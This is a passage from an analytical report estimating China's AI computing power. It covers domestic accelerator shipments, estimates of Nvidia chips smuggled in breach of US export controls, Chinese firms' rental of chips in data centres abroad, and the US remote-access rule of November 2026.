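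IDC's breakdown is not fully consistent. Baptista and Pan report that Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon shipped 95% of the 1.016 million accelerators that are not graphics chips. Subtracting Huawei's shipments leaves about 390,000 for the other three, but their market shares correspond to only about 320,000. Rounding explains less than half of the gap.

Third-quarter filings show that growth continued.

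| Company | Third-quarter revenue, billion yuan | Change from a year earlier | Inventory at end of September, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hygon | 5.86 | +45% | 8.9 |
| Cambricon | 3.53 | +104% | 11.7 |
| Moore Threads | 1.55 | +1,774% | 3.4 |
| MetaX | 1.5 | +367% | Not available |

Cambricon's third-quarter revenue corresponds to about 64,000 cards, or 17,000 H100 equivalents. Its nine-month total of about 173,000 cards matches ChinaTalk's earlier count for the company's whole history.

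IDC's 2025 shares suggest that ChinaTalk's spring count missed about 16,000 H100e of MetaX and Iluvatar cards. The total by the end of September 2026 is roughly 320,000 to 410,000 H100e if we add those cards to the count, along with the first-half range of 67,000 to 129,000 and a third quarter at the same pace. The low end covers only four firms' sales in 2026, while the high end includes AMD's. Both ends may double-count some early 2026 sales, since ChinaTalk's figures for the larger firms could already include them.

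### One supply of wafers and memory

Cambricon aimed to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026, including 300,000 of its best models, the Siyuan 590 and 690, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech firm Cambricon looks to step into Nvidia void*. After selling about 173,000 in the first nine months, it would need to sell about 327,000 in the fourth quarter to reach that target. At 2025 prices, those chips would bring in 18 billion yuan, five times its third-quarter revenue.

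Low yields at SMIC and limited HBM could hold Cambricon back, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Cambricon, Huawei and the other designers compete for some of the same wafers and memory. A 2026 note on Hygon from the Chinese financial site 中财网, *海光信息Q4业绩提速在即 新一代CPU DCU落地放量*, attributes the company's slower third-quarter growth to tight HBM supply and late deliveries.

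Companies are paying early to secure parts, according to their filings. Cambricon's advance payments to suppliers quadrupled in nine months to 3.0 billion yuan, and Hygon's doubled. Yicai reports that Moore Threads' advance payments rose 45% to 2.6 billion yuan, and that its inventory exceeded its revenue for the nine months. At the 2025 cost per card, Cambricon's inventory would be enough for about 470,000 cards. That is a generous estimate of what it could finish in 2027, because parts have become more expensive and memory may run short.

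Estimates of the nine firms' output also have to be consistent with those for Huawei. Epoch AI's Huawei estimate leaves other companies 20% of the 13 million foreign HBM stacks and about a quarter of CXMT's 2026 output, or 2.95 million stacks. If each card needed four stacks and one package in five failed, that would be enough for 590,000 cards. By IDC's counts, however, the other Chinese firms shipped roughly 1.5 million cards from January 2025 to June 2026, assuming that AMD kept to its 2025 pace. Many of these cards probably use fewer stacks or ordinary memory, and some may use HBM from the grey market. If that does not explain the gap, Huawei received less than 80% of the foreign stacks, and Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei is too high.

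Shifting memory from Huawei to Cambricon would yield more chips but less total computing power. After packaging losses, a million memory stacks would make about 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, or 77,000 H100e. With the same losses, they would make 200,000 four-stack cards as fast as Cambricon's, or 52,000 H100e. Estimators who raise Cambricon's output without evidence of additional memory should therefore lower Huawei's, which may reduce their estimate of China's total computing power even as the number of chips rises.

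## Smuggled chips: estimating what is hidden from what is caught

Smuggled chips are controlled chips that someone physically brought into China in breach of US rules. Smugglers don't report their sales, so analysts estimate the total from the cases that prosecutors and journalists have exposed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) puts the total smuggled by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At that median, smuggling would have brought more computing power into China than legal imports did.

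The estimate leaves out chips that stay abroad and serve Chinese customers remotely. It should also leave out smuggled HBM, because the Huawei chips that contain it are already counted.

Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The diversion estimate covers chips that left lawful supply chains outside China. The resale estimate is the number of sellers in China's grey market multiplied by the number of chips each one sells. Every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then reach a Chinese user, so the two results should roughly agree.

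### Diversion: from twelve cases to a total

Epoch AI lists twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two of the cases account for almost 90% of the computing power.

The larger one concerns Supermicro, a Californian server maker. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with the company with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China. Supermicro itself is not a defendant. Epoch AI converts the money into about 80,000 chips, half of them Blackwell-generation B200s at 2.5 H100e each:

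(40,000 × 2.5) + (40,000 × 1.0) = 140,000 H100e

The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out their capacity. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as possible diversion and assumes that 80% were B200s, which gives about 111,000 H100e. The other ten cases add about 30,000 H100e, with the largest involving 10,000 H100s.

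Two adjustments turn the allegations into an estimate. Some allegations are false or exaggerated, so Epoch AI keeps about 80% of the total. Many schemes never come to light, so it divides by a detection rate, the share of smuggled computing power that public allegations have exposed. Its median rate is about 25%. Applied to the whole list, this gives

282,000 × 80% ÷ 25% ≈ 900,000 H100e

Epoch AI's own diversion estimate is much lower, at 530,000, because it doesn't take the two largest allegations at face value. It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. Using the middle of each range:

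Supermicro: 141,000 × 75% ≈ 106,000

Megaspeed: 111,000 × 50% ≈ 56,000

Ten other cases: 30,000

192,000 × 80% ÷ 25% ≈ 610,000 H100e

The remaining difference from 530,000 is unsurprising, since midpoints only roughly represent the ranges used in a simulation. The next table repeats the calculation with other detection rates, keeping accuracy at 80%.

| Allegations counted | 10% detected | 25% detected | 80% detected |
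|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve cases in full | 2.3 million | 900,000 | 280,000 |
| Supermicro at 75%, Megaspeed at 50% | 1.5 million | 610,000 | 190,000 |
| Supermicro at 75%, Megaspeed at zero | 1.1 million | 430,000 | 140,000 |

The middle row nearly reproduces Epoch AI's 90% interval for diversion, which runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million H100e. Almost all the width comes from the detection rate, which Epoch AI puts at 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a note. With a maximum of 60%, the low end of the middle row would be about 260,000 instead of 190,000.

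### How much goes undetected

The 25% detection rate comes from other crimes. Epoch AI cites detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud, and argues that chip smuggling is more like fraud than like drug smuggling. Investigators who catch a repeat offender can trace earlier shipments through company records, so they may detect far more chips than they intercept. The analogy is reasonable, but no data on chips support it.

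Applying one detection rate to every case is a problem when two cases dominate. A scheme that moves tens of thousands of chips needs a large buyer, a cooperative supplier and hundreds of millions of dollars, so it is probably easier to notice than a trader with a few dozen. If investigators have exposed every scheme on the scale of Supermicro and Megaspeed, and a quarter of the smaller ones, the middle row's discounts give a total of only about 225,000 H100e. If they have exposed a tenth of the smaller ones, the total is about 370,000.

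However, investigations are slow, so much of the smuggling may not yet be public. According to The Straits Times' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, the alleged Supermicro scheme began around October 2023, and charges came almost two and a half years later. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) reports that the front company accounted for 5% of Supermicro's revenue during 2024 and 2025. If a customer of that size could escape public notice for so long, other large schemes from 2025 may not surface before 2027 or 2028. The size of the known cases is therefore a reason to give more weight to totals of 200,000 to 400,000 than Epoch AI does, but not to treat them as the most likely.

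*Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that US prosecutors charged a California man in October 2026 with sending $300 million of AI servers to China. At the Supermicro case's average of about $17,700 per H100e, that is 17,000 H100e. Adding them to the list of known cases without changing the detection rate would raise the estimated total by about 54,000 H100e. But the 25% rate already allowed for hidden schemes like this one, so if the shipments took place before 2026, most of the adjustment should go into a higher detection rate.

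A single case can change an estimate substantially. After the Supermicro charges, ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, because the charges raised the lowest amount of smuggling that its author thought plausible.

### Resale: sellers multiplied by volume

The resale method comes from Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Epoch AI adopted their ranges for 2024 with small changes: 38 to 150 sellers, each moving between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two ends, is a sensible middle for ranges this lopsided:

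√(38 × 150) ≈ 75 sellers

√(204 × 12,000) ≈ 1,560 chips per seller

75 × 1,560 ≈ 117,000 chips

Some buyers arrange their own imports instead of using grey-market sellers. Epoch AI thinks about 82% of smuggled chips go through sellers, and counting the rest raises the estimate to about 143,000. A full simulation gives a higher estimate because a few very large sellers raise the total more than the many small ones lower it.

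The number of sellers comes from newspapers. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. A month later The New York Times counted nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11. One seller described orders of 200 to 300 chips and another a single order of 2,000. An advertisement doesn't prove that a shop has stock, and several traders may offer the same server, so the count of sellers could be too high. The volume estimates are even less reliable, because they extrapolate from a few remembered deals to a whole year.

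For 2025, Epoch AI widened the range to between 20 and 200 sellers and allowed for much larger volumes from April to July, when the H20 needed a licence and Chinese buyers lost their main legal source. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of chips in those months, and that one seller, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e.

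The resale method gives a total of about 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines this with the diversion estimate by repeatedly drawing one value from each distribution and averaging the two, with more weight on diversion. Both distributions have long upper tails, so an occasional very large draw from either raises the average. As a result, the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure despite the greater weight on diversion.

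Averaging also narrows the interval. The combined low end of 290,000 is above the low ends of both estimates, 180,000 and 230,000. That would be reasonable if the two methods had unrelated errors, but both rely on investigative journalism. If reporters have made the trade look bigger than it is, both estimates are too high. Choosing one of the two estimates at random in each run, instead of averaging them, would give an interval of very roughly 200,000 to 2 million. Epoch AI also writes that the true total is almost certainly above 300,000 H100e, which is more confident than its simulation supports, since about one run in twenty falls below 290,000.

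### Why CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI differ

CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives a 2024 estimate of 10,000 to several hundred thousand smuggled chips, with a median of about 140,000. ChinaTalk added its own simulation for 2025 and reached 452,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Epoch AI reran the published code and compared the results with its own.

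| Year | Estimate | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 | 103,000 | 0.76 |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 0.94 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 | 1.44 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 | 1.71 |

For 2024, the main dispute is how many smuggled chips were old A100s, which count as only 0.32 H100e each. Grunewald and Fist estimate that about 67% were H100s and H200s, while Epoch AI estimates about 83%. For 2025, the question is how many were Blackwells. Epoch AI assumes about half, which would average 1.75 H100e per chip if the Blackwells were B200s and the rest were H100s. Under the same assumption about chip types, ChinaTalk's average of 1.44 implies about 30%.

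The difference in chip mix explains slightly less than half of the gap for 2025. At ChinaTalk's average H100e per chip, the extra 64,000 chips in Epoch AI's count would add about 92,000 H100e, and Epoch AI's more powerful mix accounts for the other 76,000. Epoch AI's mix is better supported, at least from April onwards, because the Supermicro indictment describes B200 shipments starting that month and the Financial Times called the B200 the most widely available model on the grey market.

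ChinaTalk's total also counts each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as one H100. If those chips included the A100s that Grunewald and Fist assumed, the total would fall from 452,000 to about 415,000.

The agreement among the CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its data on sellers and volumes from the same CNAS paper. Only Epoch AI's diversion estimate is largely separate from that paper, and it depends on the detection rate.

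### The two large cases since April

Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer" in the Supermicro case, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls. His plea makes it much harder to deny the diversion, but it doesn't settle how many servers reached China. The indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that went there, in April and May 2025, and alleges more loosely that most of the intermediary's orders went to China. Counting only the $510 million would lower the worked estimate from about 610,000 H100e to 370,000, which seems too strict given the broader allegation.

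The company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges. He was due to go on trial on 2 November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, and the third defendant is a fugitive. The same article reports that the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving banned Nvidia hardware. As of mid-November, the allegations had not been proven in court, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

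Adding the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases together also requires checking that they don't include the same chips. The Straits Times' *US probes if Alice Huang helped smuggle Super Micro products* carries Bloomberg's report that the intermediary in the indictment was OBON, a Bangkok company. It also includes Supermicro's statement that Megaspeed was never its customer. Both support Epoch AI's choice to add the cases together. But the Justice Department is looking into whether entities linked to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, helped smuggle Supermicro products, so some overlap is possible.

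The Megaspeed evidence has changed more. In November 2026 the Justice and Commerce Departments confirmed a criminal investigation into the company (Tom's Hardware, *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*). Megaspeed has not been charged and says it complies with all laws. Nvidia said in late 2025 that its inventory checks had found everything in place, and later said that the missing hardware was in other warehouses it had checked.

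*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Bloomberg's reasons for doubting those checks. Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips sold to Megaspeed through its hardware partners, and that count was 50,000 short. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia did not say how many chips it found in the extra warehouses. If the 50,000 chips left out of the sales count are the ones missing from the sites, a check against that count could have found nothing wrong.

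Malaysian trade records also show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales to the company. Nvidia says that Washington has since allowed it to send parts and replacement components. These imports do not prove smuggling, because Megaspeed has a lawful use for chips in Malaysia. UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* reports that Megaspeed provides computing capacity to large Chinese technology firms and that Alibaba is its biggest customer. Chips used this way belong with rented capacity abroad. Counting Megaspeed's whole fleet as rented capacity and the missing 50,000 chips as smuggled would count those 50,000 twice.

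The worked estimate of 610,000 H100e would rise to about 790,000 if all 50,000 chips turned out to be in China, and fall to about 430,000 if Nvidia found them all in warehouses. No other single fact that investigators could plausibly establish soon would change the estimate as much.

### Customs records

Trade data provide a check that does not depend on smugglers being caught. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a September 2026 analysis in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China, so an importer there has less reason to misdescribe a shipment than an exporter in Malaysia.

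The $3.2 billion gap equals 128,000 to 180,000 H100e, depending on the price used. H100s in Epoch AI's case list cost about $25,000 each, while the Supermicro servers, which have newer chips, cost about $17,700 per H100e. Smugglers charge more, often 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and if the Chinese records include that markup, the gap could be as small as 64,000 H100e.

Ordinary trade could also produce part of this pattern. Customs offices usually record imports by the country where the goods were made and exports by the place where they were sent. A server built in Malaysia and shipped through Hong Kong can therefore appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysia's figures as an export to Hong Kong. Some of those servers may have held legal H20s, or no AI chips at all. Epoch AI claims only that the pattern is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggling.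 Even if all of it was smuggling, adding it to the 660,000 could double-count chips already included in the Megaspeed allegations or the grey-market sales.

One-sided trade figures are much weaker evidence. Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, more than four times the figure a year earlier, and Tom's Hardware discussed whether the machines were going on to China. But buyers were also hurrying to import before the planned AI Diffusion Rule, and Malaysia was building its own data centres.

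C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, looked for individual shipments instead. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found at least 56 restricted chips in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents and thinks its figures almost certainly understate the trade. At $25,000 a chip, the shipments come to about 540 chips, roughly 0.1% of Epoch AI's median count. This proves that smuggling happens but doesn't help estimate its size, because the trade could be large and rarely leave a readable record, or it could be much smaller.

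### Whether the chips work, and what happened in 2026

Nvidia's response to the smuggling allegations concerns the value of smuggled chips as much as their number. In a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *The Super Micro AI accelerator smuggling scandal*, the company called diversion to China "a losing proposition across the board" because it provides no service or support for such systems, and described enforcement as rigorous and effective. The Supermicro plea makes the claim about enforcement hard to accept, but the claim about support deserves more weight.

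A large training run keeps thousands of chips working in step, so the failure of one can stop the others until engineers repair or replace it. A buyer without Nvidia's spare parts and technical help will lose more time to each failure. Chips that answer users' questions work in small groups, so a failure interrupts only that group's output. ChinaTalk considers it unclear to what extent smuggled chips can be used in large clusters and how easily engineers outside Nvidia can fix its hardware. Buyers do seem to find a use for the chips, since they probably wouldn't pay up to twice the manufacturer's price for servers they expected to break down.

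Order size also affects whether smuggled chips can supply a large cluster. Grey-market orders of 200 or 300 chips could hardly supply a cluster of 10,000 unless one buyer placed dozens of them. The $510 million of servers in the Supermicro indictment, however, would equal about 16,000 chips in two months at that case's average of about $31,000 per chip, enough for a large cluster if one customer received them all. The stock should therefore count smuggled chips at their full H100e, and the estimate of effective compute should account for their lack of support. Permanent losses probably matter less to the count. If 5% of the chips failed beyond repair each year for two years, the median would fall by only about 65,000 H100e.

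The CNAS estimate covers only 2024, and those by ChinaTalk and Epoch AI stop at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects that the breakup of several large smuggling operations may have reduced the flow since then. US rules now allow, on paper, some sales that once required smuggling, yet the price of an H200 server on the mainland roughly tripled in the year to October 2026. That rise is equally consistent with less smuggling and with growing demand. A total for December 2026 also needs an estimate of smuggling during 2026. Anything from a small fraction of the 2025 flow of 480,000 H100e to all of it is defensible.

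## Computing power rented abroad

A Chinese company that can't buy advanced Nvidia chips can rent them from a data centre in another country, such as Malaysia or Japan, and use them over the internet. The sellers include large American cloud companies such as Oracle and smaller "neoclouds" that specialise in renting out AI chips. Rented capacity is the largest of the four parts of ChinaTalk's national estimate, at about 1 million H100e, and also the least certain.

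### What the law allowed before November 2026

American export rules were written for goods, software and technical information that cross a border. In 2009 BIS advised that a company supplying computing capacity is not the exporter when a customer uses that capacity to create and download controlled data, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that the service falls outside the rules because the provider ships nothing to the user.

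The October 2023 controls barred the export of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, so a Chinese company could not put its own H100s in a Malaysian data centre. The rule left unclear whether a Malaysian company could buy the same chips and rent the Chinese company time on them, but the industry assumed that it could.

Renting inside the United States was legally safer still, because a sale to a company operating there is not an export, even if its parent company is foreign. TweakTown's *Loophole* repeats a report by The Information that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was renting Nvidia chips from Oracle in the United States. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Tan (2026) thinks Chinese firms mostly prefer third countries, because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home.

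BIS now says the 2023 rule always barred such renting in third countries, according to National Law Review. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier arrangements contestable, and BIS weakened its case by asking Congress for the power to regulate remote access. The dispute changes little for an estimator, because a rented chip adds the same computing power whether or not the lease was lawful.

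### Named sites and their chips

ChinaTalk's method starts from individual sites. For each site, the estimator needs the number of chips, the date they started running, and the share that Chinese customers use. Press reports usually give the number of chips, often before installation.

The clearest case is INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. At 2.5 H100e each, that is about 5,800 H100e. Tencent's deal is larger. Tan reports that in December 2025 it agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or 37,500 H100e. That is $80,000 per chip, more than the roughly $69,000 per chip that ByteDance's hardware in Malaysia was expected to cost. At that price, the customer in effect finances the hardware, although the provider owns it.

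ByteDance's work with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian provider, shows how far plans can run ahead of installed chips. Aolani has leased H100 servers to ByteDance in Malaysia since February 2025, according to The Decoder. In March 2026 Reuters carried a Wall Street Journal report that the two companies planned to install about 36,000 B200s there, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. At the time, Aolani had about $100 million of hardware in total. In H100e:

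Planned: 36,000 × 2.5 = 90,000 H100e

Running in March 2026: $100 million ÷ $25,000 per H100 ≈ 4,000 H100e

An estimator who booked the announcement as stock would have overstated Aolani's contribution by a factor of more than 20.

Alibaba's largest documented supplier is Megaspeed, the Singapore company under criminal investigation in the United States. Business Today's *US China chip war escalates* reports an IFP estimate that Megaspeed rents about 86,000 chips to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. These chips equal 86,000 H100e if they are all H100s and 215,000 H100e if they are all B200s. The 50,000 chips allegedly missing from Megaspeed's sites remain in the smuggling estimate.

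| Chinese user | Provider and place | Chips | H100e | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Data centre in Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwells | 5,800 | Running in November 2025 |
| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia | H100s | About 4,000 | Running in March 2026 |
| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | 90,000 | Planned in March 2026 |
| Tencent | Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 B200s | 37,500 | Contract of December 2025 |
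| Alibaba and others | Megaspeed, Southeast Asia | About 86,000 | 86,000 to 215,000 | Reported as rented out |

Without ByteDance's planned B200s, the table totals 133,000 to 262,000 H100e. Even the high end is only about a quarter of ChinaTalk's median, so that estimate depends heavily on sites with no published count of the chips Chinese firms use.

### The data centres of Johor

The most important of these sites is in Johor, the Malaysian state across the water from Singapore. ByteDance uses a cluster there with Oracle, and ChinaTalk calls that cluster the biggest variable in its simulation.

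Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) shows how an outsider can measure a campus in Johor without a chip count. Epoch AI estimates the power available to the computers from satellite and drone images, cooling equipment and company statements. It then works out how many chips that power can run. Its figures imply the following power per H100e:

End of 2024: 50 MW ÷ 34,000 ≈ 1.47 kW

Added by January 2026: 190 MW ÷ 248,000 ≈ 0.77 kW

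Added by October 2026: 233 MW ÷ 302,000 ≈ 0.77 kW

The drop comes from the chips, because Epoch AI assumes H100s in the first buildings and B300s, a newer and more efficient Blackwell model, in the later ones. On that assumption, the campus grew from 282,000 H100e in January 2026 to 584,000 in October. With H100s in every building, the same 473 MW would run only about 320,000.

The October figure is also partly a forecast. In April the last four buildings looked mostly complete, and Epoch AI assumed they would take three months to finish and three more to reach full capacity. More than half of the 584,000 H100e depends on that schedule.

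The main obstacle to an estimate is that Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown. The documented total would be between 717,000 and 846,000 H100e as of October if Chinese firms use the whole campus, but it stays below 262,000 if they use none of it.

### ChinaTalk's million

ChinaTalk's simulation puts a range on each known project abroad, including those of ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. The range is narrow where reporters have confirmed the number of chips, as for INF Tech. The simulation adds ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres, drawn from tender documents and press reports, then scales up the sum to allow for undiscovered access. The median estimate is 1,026,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

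The article gives no value for the multiplier, which can affect the estimate as much as any single site. The known and estimated sites would come to about 684,000 H100e with a multiplier of 1.5, or about 513,000 with a multiplier of 2. Undiscovered access certainly exists. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their capacity serves Chinese companies, and none would answer. It considers the neoclouds even less understood, having heard many stories of Chinese customers pressing them for capacity.

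Tender documents are also limited as evidence because they record only what a buyer wanted. Tan counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries, but some of them may never have signed a contract.

Rented capacity can also change hands quickly. A chip that a Chinese laboratory rents in March may serve an American start-up in June, so an estimate of the rented stock covers only the contracts in force on one date. The stock of chips that Chinese companies own abroad is easier to define, but it should include only chips that are running, which for now excludes the H200s in storage in Hong Kong.

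### Starting from world sales

In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (22 May 2026), Cassia King starts from Epoch AI's count of the chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon supplied from 2022 to the end of 2025 and subtracts those that Chinese firms could not be renting.

| Step | H100e left |
|---|---|
| Chips sold worldwide | About 20 million |
| After removing buyers that don't run clouds, and sales to China | About 16 million |
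| After removing capacity that American frontier laboratories use | About 11 million |
| After sorting through the remaining smaller buyers | About 9 million |

The 9 million is a very loose upper bound because it includes every chip that banks, universities and start-ups around the world rent. King adds up what journalists have reported to get a lower bound of 670,000 H100e. She thinks the true figure is probably close to that, if the reports are accurate. Her lower bound is about 7% of the rentable total, and ChinaTalk's median is about 11%.

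Subtraction can't narrow the answer much further. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates Google's own TPU chips at almost 4 million H100e, with an interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million. That interval is 1.4 million wide, twice the quantity King is trying to estimate. The 9 million probably also includes some smuggled chips, since these are recorded as belonging to buyers outside China.

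King cites ChinaTalk's estimate as similar to hers, but this only mildly supports her figure because both draw on the same press reports about the same companies. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 1.5. If both counted roughly the same known sites, that factor would be the allowance for undiscovered access.

King also writes that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be raising China's computing power by over 60%. If the added capacity is 670,000 H100e, this implies a base of at most 1.1 million. ChinaTalk counts 1.8 million inside China, and the increase over that base would be about 37%.

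For spring 2026, 600,000 to 1.1 million H100e seems the most defensible range. King's count of reports supports the low end, and the estimate should clearly include some allowance for unreported leases. Reaching 1.8 million would take either most of the Johor capacity or a large hidden trade with neoclouds, and there is little direct evidence of such a trade.

### What rented chips are good for

Network delay probably doesn't prevent Chinese firms from using rented chips abroad for large-scale training, though ChinaTalk cites it as a reason to doubt that they can. During a training run, the chips exchange results many times a second, so they have to be close together, but the engineers can be far away. The link to China carries training data out and a finished model back, and neither transfer is urgent. Delay would cause trouble only if a company split one run between Johor and a site in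 China.

Network delay is a small problem even when chips abroad answer users in China. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, and Johor is roughly 3,800 kilometres from Shanghai, so a round trip takes at least 38 milliseconds. Real cables take longer routes, but a chatbot usually spends several seconds writing an answer. Delay matters even less for training, and Tan finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models.

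A commenter on ChinaTalk's article suggested a more convincing obstacle, China's own rules on sending user data abroad. Companies must pass a government security assessment before they export data that the state classes as important, or personal information on a large scale. A Chinese developer can send public web text to Malaysia without much difficulty, but sending the chat records of millions of Chinese users is harder. Answering those users from a foreign data centre is also harder, because their questions would have to leave the country.

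Rented chips therefore suit the first and largest stage of training, which uses mostly public text, as well as experiments and services for customers outside China. ByteDance, for example, plans to use Aolani for research and development outside China and to meet growing demand from customers around the world. Chips in China are better suited to serving Chinese users and to tuning models on their data. A company with both can divide its work between them, but a million H100e in Malaysia can't replace a million in Guizhou.

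The size of each lease also matters. Tan notes that INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to adjust an advanced model but far too few to train a new one. A million H100e spread across leases of that size would support a great deal of research but not a frontier training run.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

BIS (2026) released its rule on remote access in mid-November and said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the drafting. The rule took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that it knows gives Chinese firms more than 12,000,000 TPP. That limit equals about 750 H100s, or 300 B200s, so INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells would provide more than seven times as much.

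The limit applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones that share computing work, according to National Law Review (2026). A company could in theory rent 749 H100s in each of 100 unconnected data centres, about 75,000 H100e in total, but could not combine them for one large training run.

The control also applies to chips that are already installed. If a data centre later starts serving Chinese customers above the limit, its operator needs BIS's permission. Suppliers must keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns them, and must treat a refusal to provide information as a warning sign. Data centres that were already serving Chinese firms above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for each user, if the chips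 do nothing else and the provider files a notice with BIS. The exemption is clearly useful to ByteDance, whose main business depends on such systems.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports listing the product, quantity, TPP and end users. BIS will therefore soon have much better data on Southeast Asia than any outside estimator. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces its own licence requirement.

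### Halted shipments and loans

Chip suppliers reacted within days. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Freedom Bunker's *Causing Sheer Chaos* (2026). Haider's *Neoclouds Told To Choose* relays a CNBC report that chip sellers now refuse to sell to any neocloud that rents capacity to Chinese firms. Previously, Nvidia had turned away only neoclouds that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese firms.

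Lenders pulled back as well. A $480 million loan for Aolani's ByteDance chips is on hold. At the project's cost of about $27,800 per H100e, the loan would have paid for about 17,000 of the planned 90,000 H100e. At least one fund declined to join a $300 million loan for chips in Thailand intended for Tencent, and one bank turned down a $372 million loan for a Malaysian data centre serving Alibaba. A $6.6 billion loan to Bridge Data Centers, whose Malaysian sites serve ByteDance among others, is under review. None of this planned capacity belongs in a total for December 2026. But the halted orders and pending loans suggest that Chinese demand for rented capacity was still growing when the rule arrived, so a spring estimate is probably too low for early November.

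Some capacity already in use may also be leaving. Freedom Bunker quotes a market note reporting an unusual volume of used B300 systems for sale since the rule, as operators in Southeast Asia try to cut their exposure. Nobody has measured how many of those chips had been serving Chinese customers. Active leases count in full until an operator ends them, and the figure needs a new estimate after 17 February.

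### The Remote Access Security Act and China's response

The new rule may not last in its present form, because BIS's authority to regulate a service is in doubt. The Remote Access Security Act would settle the question by extending the export control law to remote access. The House of Representatives passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. According to Latham & Watkins, a companion bill was in a Senate committee as of March. BIS would still have to decide which chips, users and uses need a licence, because the Act itself would impose no limits.

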